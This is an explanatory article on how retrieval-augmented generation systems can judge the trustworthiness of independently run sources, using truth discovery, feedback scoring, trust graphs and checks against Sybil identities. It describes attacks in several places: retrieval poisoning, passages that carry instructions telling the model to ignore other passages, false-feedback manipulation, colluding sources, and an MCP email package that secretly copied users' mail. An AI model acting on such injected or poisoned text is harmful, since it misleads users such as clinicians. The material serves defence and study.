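# Trust and verification when a language model retrieves from independently run sources

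## What changes when retrieval sources have different owners

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer with those passages in its prompt. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Facebook's AI research team in 2020. RAG lets a model use documents that were never in its training data, such as last week's news or a company's internal manuals, and it lets readers check the answer against the retrieved passages.

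Many RAG systems retrieve from documents that one organisation holds and maintains. Others retrieve from collections owned by many organisations, each of which keeps its own documents and shares only the passages that match a question. Whoever combines those passages has to decide how far to trust text from collections they cannot inspect, clean or correct.

### How RAG works

Before receiving any questions, the system splits each document into chunks of perhaps a paragraph. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. A database stores the vectors.

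When a user asks something, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector too, and the retriever looks up the stored vectors nearest to it. Often a second model, the reranker, then compares the question with each candidate more closely and puts the candidates in a better order. The system pastes the best few passages into the prompt next to the question, and the language model writes an answer from the two together. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, put the whole procedure in one line:

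answer = G(q, R(q, D))

Here q is the question, D the database, R the retriever and G the language model.

No term in that formula represents whether a passage is true. The retriever measures closeness of meaning, and a passage that gives 4 grams as the daily limit for paracetamol is about as close to a question about the limit as a passage that gives 40 grams. In an ordinary system, protection from the 40-gram passage comes largely from whoever manages D.

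### From one administrator to many operators

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a single administrator collects the documents, cleans them, removes duplicates and builds the index. Each of these steps is also a safeguard. Cleaning can catch pages with errors, and removing duplicates stops copies of one claim from filling every slot in the prompt. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) points out that, unlike the open web, a fixed collection has known contents and few people with permission to write to it.

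According to *ContextNest* (2026), the basic RAG pipeline has no mechanism for tracking who wrote a document, which version went into an answer, or whether someone altered the text after indexing. But an administrator can add this tracking because they have the files.

Many owners cannot hand over their documents. Neague, Pires and colleagues (2026) note in *ZeroRAG* that a hospital network cannot pool patient records in a shared index without further access controls, and research institutes may hold proprietary data that they do not want to share freely. So the owners keep their documents, and queries are sent to each owner's search service. A *source* is a collection of documents under one operator's control, together with the search service that the operator offers over it. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the source and decides what it returns. The *aggregator* queries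 several sources and combines what they return into one answer.

Hwang and colleagues extend their formula to multiple sources by splitting D into parts S_1 to S_N, one for each source, and drawing a separate answer from each: answer_i = G(q, R(q, S_i)). The aggregator, which builds the final answer, still runs a single retriever R on every source. When the sources have different owners, R becomes R_i, a search method that operator i chooses and may change, and the aggregator sees only its output.

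When sources have different owners, the aggregator can no longer see each source's whole collection. Eight passages out of several million give little idea of the rest, and an empty reply may mean either that the source holds nothing relevant or that its operator chose to return nothing.

Separate ownership also removes central control over the search method. In the system of Lu and colleagues, the owners decide what to share and under which retrieval policy. As a result, relevance scores from different sources may not be on the same scale. Neague and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every participant runs the same embedding model. Stripelis, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Federated Intelligence Retrieval*, avoid it by merging passages by position alone. A passage in position i of its source's list, counting from zero, scores 1/(60 + i + 1). The top passage from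 every source therefore scores 1/61 regardless of its quality, and a prompt with room for eight passages from four sources would take two from each. This rule is sensible if the sources are about equally good, but in this example it would give a bad source a quarter of the prompt.

The aggregator also cannot correct errors in a source's documents. It can drop a false passage or stop querying the source, but the document stays unchanged and the source can return it for later queries. The aggregator is also not notified when content changes, so a source's good record from March may describe a collection that the operator replaced in June.

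Keeping sources under separate ownership also has benefits. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a central index exposes users' questions and the retrieved text to whoever hosts it, and that its failure takes down the whole system. Whether separate retrieval reduces accuracy depends partly on how clean the pooled data would have been.

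### Three settings

The open web is the largest case. AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine, had passed a billion monthly users by May 2026, according to *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026). Google's guide for site owners says that the model turns a question into several related searches, Google's ranking systems fetch pages from its index, and the model writes from those pages. For example, "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" also yields a search for weed killers and one for ways to avoid chemicals. Google controls the index and the ranking, while site owners write and revise the pages and have a say in whether Google may use them in these features. Google therefore can't correct the pages itself, but it loses much less of its ability to see what they contain.

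Federations of hospitals or firms come closer to the full loss. Each member searches its own index, and a central server merges the results. Stripelis and colleagues at Flower Labs built a recent prototype with four simulated members, which hold PubMed abstracts, the clinical reference StatPearls, medical textbooks and Wikipedia, in collections of 126,000 to 29.9 million snippets. Its defences are designed for a server that might spy on the documents members send, but its merging rule assumes that those documents belong in the results. The field is still young, and Chakraborty, Dahal and Gupta (2025), in *Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found only 18 primary studies from 2020 to 2025, with healthcare the most common application.

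In the third setting, an AI agent calls outside data services as tools. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) separates this "agentic" RAG from the narrower kind, in which the language model plays no part in retrieval. Agents often reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to data and software. HealthEx, a health-data company, offers an MCP connector for Anthropic's Claude. According to HLTH's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude* (2026), the connector lets Claude subscribers link their medical records from more than 50,000 provider organisations, and Claude then fetches only the portions it needs. Pennic (2026) reports in *HealthEx Launches Health Record Connector for Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse* that the company also launched a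 connector for Meta's agent Muse in September 2026.

HealthEx aggregates records from thousands of operators, but the agent deals only with HealthEx, so an error in one clinic's record reaches the model under HealthEx's name. Users can also revoke access at any time, an executive told Fortune (2026), so records available for one question may be unavailable for the next.

### Four questions about a source

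Trustworthiness involves four separate questions, and a source can do well on three of them but fail the fourth.

A source's *reliability* is the share of its answers that are correct. An aggregator can estimate it by comparing the source's answers with known correct answers or with what other sources return.

An independent operator may not search its collection faithfully. It may declare one search method and run another, or quietly leave out documents that harm its interests. Cryptographic proofs and protected hardware can address this, but they don't show whether the documents are true, so a faithful search of false documents returns false passages with a valid certificate.

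One question is whether the sources are independent of one another. Five sources that copied the same page should count as one, and a single party may even run all five under different names (a Sybil attack). A system can check for this by looking at how the sources agree, especially whether they make the same mistakes.

A source's past accuracy is a weak guide to its future accuracy if its operator would gain more from a false answer than from a true one. Fees, penalties and contracts affect whether the operator gains from being accurate, but little else.

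An honest source can still be out of date. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested an Icelandic public information service that answered questions about the European Union from an archive of expert-written, editorially approved articles. The archive had honest authors and a known search method, but nobody had updated it since 2013.

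### How sources go bad

That archive is a mild case of the *careless* source, whose operator lets errors in or lets good material go out of date. Its mistakes have no target and occur wherever nobody checked, so a sample of past answers gives a fair picture of future ones, at least until there are new developments in the subject.

A *self-interested* source has a stake in particular answers. It may be accurate on other topics, and its claims may be true even where it has a stake. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou and Qian, 2026) gives the example of a vendor's product comparison with correct specifications, which causes harm when the model presents it as independent evidence. The paper proposes scoring each page for each question instead of giving each publisher a single label. Reviewers rate four things from 0 to 1: the incentive, the one-sidedness,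 how poorly the page discloses its interest, and how independent it appears. The risk score is the fourth root of the product, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Of 186 real pages that reviewers could rate, 72 scored 0.5 or more. The share was 55.3% for product recommendations and 19.6% for questions on health, money and local services. These figures are rough because each page had one reviewer and each category had five questions, but the gap is consistent with the idea that a source's average reliability does not show the topics on which it has something to sell.

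A *malicious* operator wants the aggregator to give a wrong answer. The standard technique is *poisoning*, or placing false or manipulative text where a system will retrieve it. According to Mu and colleagues, the text must resemble the target question closely enough to rank among the top passages, and once in the prompt it must mislead the model strongly enough to override what the model learned in training. The operator can do both without access to the model. On the open web, poisoning does not take much skill either. Einarsson and colleagues cite a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day.

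A *compromised* source has an honest operator, but an intruder has gained access to it. This may be the hardest case for methods that rely on track records, because the intruder inherits the good record that the operator earned.

Engineers who design for the worst case often don't distinguish between motives. They use the term *Byzantine source*, from distributed computing, for a source that may report anything, whether through malice, fault or compromise. Many systems are not designed for this case. For example, Neague and colleagues leave deliberate attempts to bias search results outside the scope of their design.

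A passage that makes no false claims can still do harm if it contains instructions for the model, such as an order to ignore the other passages. The model may follow these instructions as if the user had written them.

### Reliability, coverage and a running case

A source's reliability doesn't include its *coverage*, the share of questions for which it holds a relevant document. The Icelandic evaluation measured something close to both. Reviewers judged that 91.5% of answers from open web search addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of answers from the archive. But they flagged at least one cited source in 35% of the web answers and in only 6% of the archive answers. These rates are not strictly comparable, because reviewers could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant but archive articles only as outdated. Of the answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87%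 of those from the archive publishable after minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web.

An invented example makes the trade-off easier to calculate. An assistant for clinicians answers questions about drug doses using six sources. The design borrows from two experiments. Lu and colleagues built six sources, A to F, and corrupted between 0% and 100% of the content in each. Hwang and colleagues gave each simulated source one number for reliability and another for coverage. In the invented example, each source returns an answer whenever it holds a relevant document and otherwise returns nothing.

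| Source | Operator | Reliability | Coverage | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | University hospital pharmacy | 0.95 | 0.40 | 38 | 2 |
| B | National medicines register | 0.90 | 0.60 | 54 | 6 |
| C | Specialist medical society | 0.80 | 0.50 | 40 | 10 |
| D | Drug handbook, years out of date | 0.70 | 0.80 | 56 | 24 |
| E | Retailer's health portal | 0.60 | 0.90 | 54 | 36 |
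| F | Site that publishes false doses on purpose | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 | 54 |

B and E supply the same number of right answers, but E adds six times as many wrong ones. Asking only A and B would leave out E's wrong answers, but if the gaps in A and B are independent, both return nothing on 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of questions. Asking all six sources cuts that to about one question in a thousand, but 132 of the 380 answers returned are wrong. Lu and colleagues met a version of this problem when they divided the relevant documents among their six sources without overlap, so that even the cleanest source held only about a third of them. Favouring the most reliable source then retrieved irrelevant passages.

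The aggregator does not have this table. It sees the passages that come back, and has to work out the reliability column from those.

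## Estimating how reliable each source is

An aggregator cannot measure reliability by checking each source's answers against the truth, because it depends on the sources to find the truth. When sources disagree, working out the true answer requires some idea of which are reliable, which is what the aggregator is trying to measure.

Researchers in *truth discovery*, a branch of data mining, estimate the reliability of sources and the truth of their claims together. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe the principle these methods share: a source that often provides true information gets a high weight, and a claim from highly weighted sources is probably true. A typical program starts with equal weights and takes a vote among the sources on each question. It then re-weights each source by how often it agreed with the winning answers, and repeats the voting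 and re-weighting until the results stop changing.

The survey's example has three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians:

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Abraham Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Mahatma Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| John Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
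| Barack Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Franklin Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

Source 2 answers all six questions correctly. A simple majority vote gets four right, ties on Gandhi, and wrongly puts Obama's birth in Kenya. Truth discovery can get all six right, because Source 2's answers to the other four questions give it enough weight to decide these two.

### Agreement among sources

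Hwang and colleagues adapted this loop to retrieval in a method called RA-RAG (reliability-aware RAG). It first generates test questions from the sources' documents. For example, it turns a page's claim that 5G networks cause COVID-19 into the question "What causes COVID-19?" The language model then answers every question once per source, using only that source's passages.

Some of the model's answers don't come from the retrieved passages. When Llama 3 8B received irrelevant documents, 26% of its answers were still correct and another 23% were made up. Without a check, a source would get credit or blame for text it never returned. RA-RAG therefore uses a second model to score how well the passages support each answer, and replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know". This cut the correct answers to 4% and the made-up ones to 5%.

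Next, the system groups answers that mean the same thing and takes a weighted vote:

winning answer = the answer with the largest total v_i among the sources that gave it

w_i = (questions on which source i gave the winning answer) / (questions on which source i gave any answer)

v_i = N × w_i − 1

Here w_i is the estimated reliability of source i, v_i is the weight of its vote, and N is the number of sources. Every v_i starts at 1. The system counts the weighted votes, computes w_i and v_i, and repeats until the weights settle or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

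The formula for v_i treats N as the number of possible answers, since N sources can give at most N different ones. A source that picked among N answers at random would be right 1/N of the time, and its weight would be zero. This fits yes/no questions poorly. A source that is right on 26% of them is evidence for the opposite answer, but with six sources the formula still gives it a positive weight of 0.56.

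One of the paper's examples is the question of when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* comes back. The correct answer is November 2017. Three of the six sources had no answer. Two sources, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, gave November 2018, and one with 0.89 gave November 2017. A plain majority picks 2018. The weighted totals are:

- November 2018: (6 × 0.26 − 1) + (6 × 0.32 − 1) = 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48
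- November 2017: 6 × 0.89 − 1 = 4.34

The estimates were also close to the true reliabilities of 0.26, 0.29 and 0.86.

To test the method at scale, Hwang and colleagues built artificial sources from three sets of trivia and search questions. For each question they had GPT-4o-mini write nine paraphrases of a correct Wikipedia passage, nine different wrong answers, and three documents supporting each wrong answer. Every source covered 60% of the questions. RA-RAG used 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 to measure accuracy. In the hardest version, each of nine sources was either good (90% reliable) or an adversary (10% reliable). The table gives the share of correct answers with Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches:

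| Adversaries among nine sources | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 0.740 | 0.719 | 0.686 | 0.634 | 0.557 | 0.454 | 0.327 |
| RA-RAG | 0.737 | 0.731 | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.672 | 0.627 | 0.558 |
| Weighted vote with the true reliabilities | 0.745 | 0.736 | 0.719 | 0.699 | 0.670 | 0.629 | 0.558 |

RA-RAG almost matches a vote that uses the sources' true reliabilities, so bad estimates explain little of its decline from 0.737 to 0.558. With seven adversaries, only two good sources can supply correct passages.

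A method relying on agreement works even when seven sources out of nine are mostly false, because each adversary picked one of the nine wrong answers at random, independently of the others. An adversary gives a wrong answer on 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of questions, so the seven together give any particular wrong answer an average of 0.42 votes. The correct answer is still the most common, with an average of 1.5 votes, of which 1.08 come from the two good sources and 0.42 from adversaries that happen to be right.

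Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real sources. They collected claims by two politicians from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and posts from an account on X that shares breaking news. They turned each claim into a yes/no question, and GPT-4o-mini answered it from the top 20 results on Google News. The last column below, which is not in the paper, shows how many claims a program would get right by giving every claim from that source the same verdict.

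| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | True reliability | Claims judged correctly | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% | 83.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% | 60.6% |
| Account on X | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% | 73.8% |

The estimates rank the three sources correctly, and the largest error is 0.078. But on individual claims, the method does much better for the politicians than for the X account. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of public information about the politicians' claims, whereas few reports could corroborate very recent posts. PolitiFact had already checked all of the politicians' claims, so some of the news results may have reported its verdicts.

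### When agreement misleads

The simulated adversaries did not collude. If all seven had backed the same wrong answer to each question, that answer would have averaged 3.78 votes against 1.5 for the correct one. By the same arithmetic, five colluding sources out of nine are enough to put the false answer ahead on average. The loop would then give the colluders the highest weights and lower the weights of the honest sources for disagreeing with them. The same thing happens if many sources have copied one mistake, so an aggregator also has to test for copying.

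The loop can also go wrong without collusion. With RA-RAG's weights and N = 3, the result for the birthplace table depends on how the program breaks a three-way tie in the first vote on Gandhi. If it picks Porbandar, Source 2 agrees with five of the six winners and gets a weight of 1.5, Source 3 agrees with four and gets a weight of 1, and Source 1 gets zero. Hawaii then beats Kenya as Obama's birthplace by 1.5 to 1, and Source 2 ends up agreeing with every winner. If the program picks Mumbai instead, Sources 2 and 3 swap weights. Maryland then beats Virginia, Kenya remains the winner for Obama, and Source 3 ends up agreeing with every winner although half of its answers are wrong.

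Both results are stable, and nothing in the table shows which one is right. An aggregator that knew for certain where Gandhi was born would get the correct result every time. With hundreds of questions, a single tie is unlikely to matter this much, but an attacker who can change enough votes would still be able to produce the wrong result. It therefore makes sense to include some test questions whose answers the aggregator has checked independently.

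Specialised topics cause a different problem, because in RA-RAG's formula an answer that no other source confirms or contradicts automatically wins its vote and counts as correct. In the clinicians' example from the previous section, source F publishes false doses and has a true reliability of 0.10. If a third of its answers concern rare drugs that no other source covers, its estimated reliability would be about 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.10 = 0.40, even if the voting on every other question were perfect. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply where there are few references to cross-check.

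A partial fix is to leave out questions on which no two sources disagree. Li and colleagues mention a study in which this improved truth discovery, but they advise caution because these questions do affect the estimates. Leaving them out removes F's undeserved credit. It also leaves the aggregator with no estimate for rare drugs, which at least accurately reflects the evidence it has.

Small samples also limit precision. Two hundred test questions would yield about 80 answers from source A (the hospital pharmacy, reliability 0.95) and 120 from source B (the medicines register, 0.90). The standard error of the difference between their estimates is about 0.037, so the 0.05 gap between A and B is too small to distinguish reliably from chance, although both would clearly be better than F.

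### Feedback on answers

Lu and colleagues estimate reliability from feedback on finished answers instead of from agreement. After each answer, a user reports whether it was correct, or the system compares it with a known answer. The sources whose documents were in the prompt then gain or lose points, depending on how much each document contributed.

There are two ways to measure the contribution of a sentence x. The first works without a known answer and uses the *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. The model answers the question from various subsets of the document's sentences, and the system records how much difference x makes:

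f(x) = average over subsets s of [F(s with x) − F(s)]

F(s) is the similarity between the answer written from subset s and the answer written from the whole document. The document's score, f(d), is the average over its sentences.

The second method needs the correct answer. A trained evaluator model measures how much the sentence reduces uncertainty about that answer:

f(x) = H(correct answer | question) − H(correct answer | question and x)

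H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Here f(d) is the score of the document's best sentence.

Each source i has a reliability score R_i, which starts at 10. If the final answer is correct, R_i increases by f(d), and if it is incorrect, R_i decreases by f(d). Each source also has a usefulness score U_i, because the model sometimes ignores the documents and answers from memory. When that happens, U_i falls by f(d) and R_i stays the same. When the answer does rest on the documents, U_i rises by f(d) whether or not the answer is correct. The usefulness score affects how often the aggregator asks a source, while the reliability score affects how it ranks the passages that come back:

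final score = (1 − α) × relevance + α × rescaled R_i

The weight α is between 0 and 1, and the rescaling puts R_i on a scale from 0 to 1.

For example, the paper lists scores for the first three sentences of a document retrieved to answer who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. The sentence that names Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen has a Shapley value of 0.3626, and the next two, about other laureates, have 0. If these three sentences were the whole document, f(d) would be 0.3626 / 3 = 0.12. A correct answer would raise the source's reliability score from 10 to 10.12, and an incorrect one would lower it to 9.88. With the evaluator model, the Röntgen sentence scores 1.08, so the source's score would move to 11.08 or 8.92, a change nine times as large.

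Lu and colleagues tested the rule with Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on six sources with different amounts of corrupted text. In the first 100 questions, the cleanest source supplied about 40% of the documents used. After about 500 questions, its share was over 80%. With the 3B model, accuracy improved as α rose from 0.1 to 0.5, but dropped to about 34% at α = 1, where relevance no longer counts. The same model reached 42.7% in the main run, which used α = 0.5.

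The rescaling step may also exaggerate early luck, because it gives the highest-scoring source 1 and the lowest 0, however close their scores are. Suppose one source has reached 10.12 and the rest are at 10. At α = 0.5, a barely relevant passage from the first source (relevance 0.2) scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, while a highly relevant one from any other source (relevance 0.9) scores 0.45.

Another weakness is that R_i is a running total, so it also rewards sources for answering often. Suppose the clinicians' assistant judged every source's answers separately, with f(d) fixed at 0.12. After 100 questions, A would have 38 right and 2 wrong, for a score of 10 + 36 × 0.12 = 14.3. B, which is less reliable but answers more questions, would score 15.8. The outdated drug handbook D (reliability 0.70) would score 13.8 and overtake the specialist society C (reliability 0.80), which would score 13.6. Dividing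 by the number of answers, as RA-RAG does, would prevent this.

### When the feedback is wrong

Lu and colleagues tested their rule on questions with known answers, but real users often can't tell whether an answer is correct. For example, a clinician who asks for the maximum dose of a drug usually asks because they don't know it.

Even accurate feedback can lower the wrong source's score. Suppose the prompt contains a passage from A that gives the daily limit for paracetamol as 4 grams and one from F that gives 40, and the model writes 40. The user reports an error, and the rule subtracts each passage's f(d) from its source's score. If the system uses the evaluator model, A can lose more than F. A's passage makes the correct answer more likely, so its f(d) is large. F's passage makes the correct answer less likely, so its f(d) may be close to zero or negative, and a negative value raises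 F's score. With Shapley values, both sources lose points, but their usefulness scores rise because the answer depended on the retrieved documents. The system may then send F more questions than before.

RA-RAG avoids this problem because it scores each source on a separate answer, but this requires one model call per source for every test question.

Feedback is also scarce. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, spread a small amount of it across many documents. Their system, TrustPropRAG, links documents that support or contradict each other and gives every document a trust score τ between 0 and 1. It chooses the scores that minimise the sum of these penalties:

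- (τ_i − τ_j)² for each supporting pair, multiplied by the confidence in that link
- (τ_i + τ_j − 1)² for each contradicting pair, multiplied in the same way
- (τ_i − y_i)² for each document with feedback, where y_i is near 1 for "reliable" and near 0 for "unreliable"

If one passage gives 4 grams and two give 40, the circular problem returns: without feedback, scores of 1, 0 and 0 produce no penalty, and neither do scores of 0, 1 and 1. A single approval of the 4-gram passage (y = 1) leaves only the first set of scores without a penalty, but a single mistaken approval of a 40-gram passage would leave only the second.

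Li and Chen tested this on three sets of 300 questions, half of them with planted contradictory documents, and simulated feedback on 30% of the documents. Averaged over the three sets, the share of responses containing the correct answer rose by 0.21 with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.23 with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The stronger models gained at least as much as the weaker one, so trust scores were still useful to models with better reading ability. In another test, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, feedback still helped when 40% of the labels were wrong.

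These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the errors were random and an attacker would put them where they do the most damage. For two of the three question sets, the researchers also simulated sources that each held either only factual documents or only false ones, and linked all documents from the same source. In a test on those two sets, removing these links reduced the share of correct answers from 0.49 to 0.44, compared with 0.31 for ordinary RAG. An aggregator of independently run sources is at a further disadvantage because it can link only the passages it has already received.

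Someone may also give false feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user of a system that trains on ratings can insert false facts into the language model. The user prompts the model until it happens to produce the false statement, upvotes it, and downvotes the alternatives. This attack changed the model, but a source's score is an easier target because it is a single number. Under the rule of Lu and colleagues, 50 false approvals at 0.12 each would raise F's score by 6 points, which is more than B earned honestly in 100 questions. Lu and colleagues keep the scores on a blockchain to prevent secret changes, but the feedback behind those scores can still be false.

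### Outside ratings and descriptions

Ratings by outside experts are available before the first question and don't depend on what the other sources return. At NewsGuard, for example, trained journalists rate news sites on nine criteria. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on social media, notes that these ratings measure the credibility of the whole site, not the accuracy of individual articles. They also cover only some kinds of source. A service for news readers is unlikely to have rated a hospital pharmacy or a research institute's archive.

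Language models give mixed results when asked to fill the gaps in source ratings. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) cites an evaluation by Yang and Menczer in which ChatGPT's ratings of news outlets correlated with experts' ratings at only 0.54. For obscure sites, models may guess. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 rated one site's credibility as low because it couldn't find any information about the site. The rating matched the experts', but the same reasoning would lead to low ratings for every new or specialised source, however reliable.

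When the ratings are accurate, the simplest way to use them is to multiply each passage's relevance score by a weight for its type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested this on 120 health documents, and precision among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The test assumed that the documents' labels identify the weak sources, but an operator who deliberately publishes false doses would presumably also choose a respectable label.

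Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, compared several ways of using ratings on harder material. They collected 611 claims for which a Google search returned both supporting and opposing pages, and took expert ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The models then had to say whether each claim was true. These are the percentages of correct verdicts when the models answered directly:

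| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Remove documents from low-rated outlets | 71.5 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Add the rating to the relevance score | 67.8 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Put a description of the outlet beside its text | 73.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Descriptions in the prompt helped slightly, raising F1 from 66.1 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 and from 70.8 to 73.1 for Mistral. About 80% of the claims were false, so a program that rejected every claim would have reached 79.5% accuracy, and F1 corrects for this imbalance. Using ratings in the ranking made the results worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that a single number loses much of what the description contains, and that the most credible outlet often doesn't have the most relevant evidence. Lu and colleagues found the same conflict between trust and relevance at α = 1.

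Descriptions barely helped people either. Four language researchers judged a sample of the claims correctly 49.5% of the time without ratings and 50.3% with them. The test was very small, but it gives no reason to think that a human reviewer could easily replace the model.

### The model's own ratings

Language models also treat sources differently without being told to. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and places, attributed to invented sources. Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim's text affected their preferences more than attributing it to more people. When the same social media user's claim appeared twice in the prompt, all the models preferred it to the government's version. When the claim appeared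 once under two users' names, the models still preferred the government's version.

Telling models to consider credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original order. Fine-tuning one small model and giving it such an instruction cut the effect by up to 79%. An aggregator can also remove duplicates before writing the prompt, but it should keep a record of which sources returned them. The experiment required models to choose immediately between fixed answers, so models that reason first may behave differently.

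More recent models have strong preferences among sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested 12 models from six providers and found that their choice of news stories depended largely on the outlet and less on the content. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, as search agents. The agents looked for products, hotels and research papers that met a list of requirements.

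Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met exactly one more requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of the two. The agent chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a site the model favoured and the better one came from a site it avoided, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed. To test whether the name itself mattered, the researchers kept a result's text the same and changed only the site it seemed to come from. All the models chose the result more often when it carried the name of a favoured site.

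Although the finding concerns hotel choices rather than factual questions, it matters for an aggregator that has measured its sources' reliability. If the prompt shows the sources' names alongside the aggregator's estimates, the model may also apply its own untested judgment of the sources, and a well-known name could outweigh a bad record. Song and colleagues found that hiding the names weakened the preference. The aggregator can replace source names in the prompt with neutral labels and its own estimates, then restore the names in the citations.

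### Sources that turn bad after earning trust

All of these estimates describe a source's past behavior. In September 2025, someone published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. It let AI agents send email through the company Postmark, which was not involved in the package. According to Postmark, the publisher built up trust over 15 versions, then used version 1.0.16 to start sending hidden copies of users' emails to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, dates the change to the same version. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the package had about 1,500 weekly downloads before a security firm flagged the update.

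Users had not trusted this package for long. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) lists the first version on 15 September and the harmful one by 17 September. The package was an email tool, not a retrieval source, but an aggregator that calls outside services through MCP faces the same risk.

The attack would not have affected a reliability score based on results, because the package still sent the emails that users asked for. Snyk compared the code before and after the attack and found that the important change was one extra recipient. A retrieval source could similarly return accurate passages while recording clinicians' questions. To detect or prevent this, someone has to inspect the source's code or restrict what the source can send out.

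If a source starts giving false answers, its reliability score eventually falls, but a long record slows the fall. Suppose source B has given 900 correct answers out of 1,000 when an intruder takes over and makes every answer false. After 100 false answers, its estimated reliability is still 900/1,100 = 0.82, and it takes 800 false answers to bring the estimate down to 0.5. An estimate from only the latest 100 answers would reach 0.5 after about 44 false answers, but chance would move it by about 0.03 in either direction even if the source hadn't changed.

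A careful intruder would leave most of B's answers alone. If B gives false doses for a single drug that accounts for 1% of its questions, its reliability falls from 0.90 to about 0.89, a change well within the noise even for the short window. RA-RAG estimates reliability in advance and needs periodic updates. Hwang and colleagues mention hacked accounts as a danger for it and suggest continuous updating as future work. Continuous updating would help against a sudden flood of false answers, but a few targeted ones would still get through unless the aggregator compared B's answers on that drug with those of other sources.

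## Finding out whether sources are independent of one another

When several sources give the same answer, their agreement is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each source is right 60% of the time, and a question has five equally likely wrong answers. An answer from one source is then 60% likely to be true. If three independent sources give the same answer, the probability rises to 98.8%, because they would rarely all make the same mistake. But if two of the three copied the third, the probability is still 60%. RA-RAG's vote would count three sources in both cases.

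To tell these cases apart, an aggregator can check who runs each source and compare the sources' answers.

### One operator under several names

In a Sybil attack, one party outvotes honest sources by setting up many of its own. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that a system without a central authority can't rule this out, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. For example, an aggregator could require each source to solve a computing puzzle so hard that one machine should manage only one at a time, but an attacker with ten times the usual computing power could still pass as ten sources. If the aggregator tested the sources on different days, a single machine could pass every test.

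The alternative is for a trusted authority to certify that each identity belongs to a different party. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check identities by hand or in person, which is expensive in a large system. The authority also has to find and revoke stolen identities.

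Most aggregators would probably use some mix of these measures:

| Measure | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Registration fee | Large numbers of throwaway identities | Attacks that bring in more than the fees cost |
| Verified legal identity | Registration under invented names | One owner registering several real companies |
| Signing key | Impersonation of a source the aggregator already knows | New identities, since anyone can create more keys for free |
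| Closed membership | Entry by unknown parties | Members with the same owner or data supplier, and intruders who take over a member's account |

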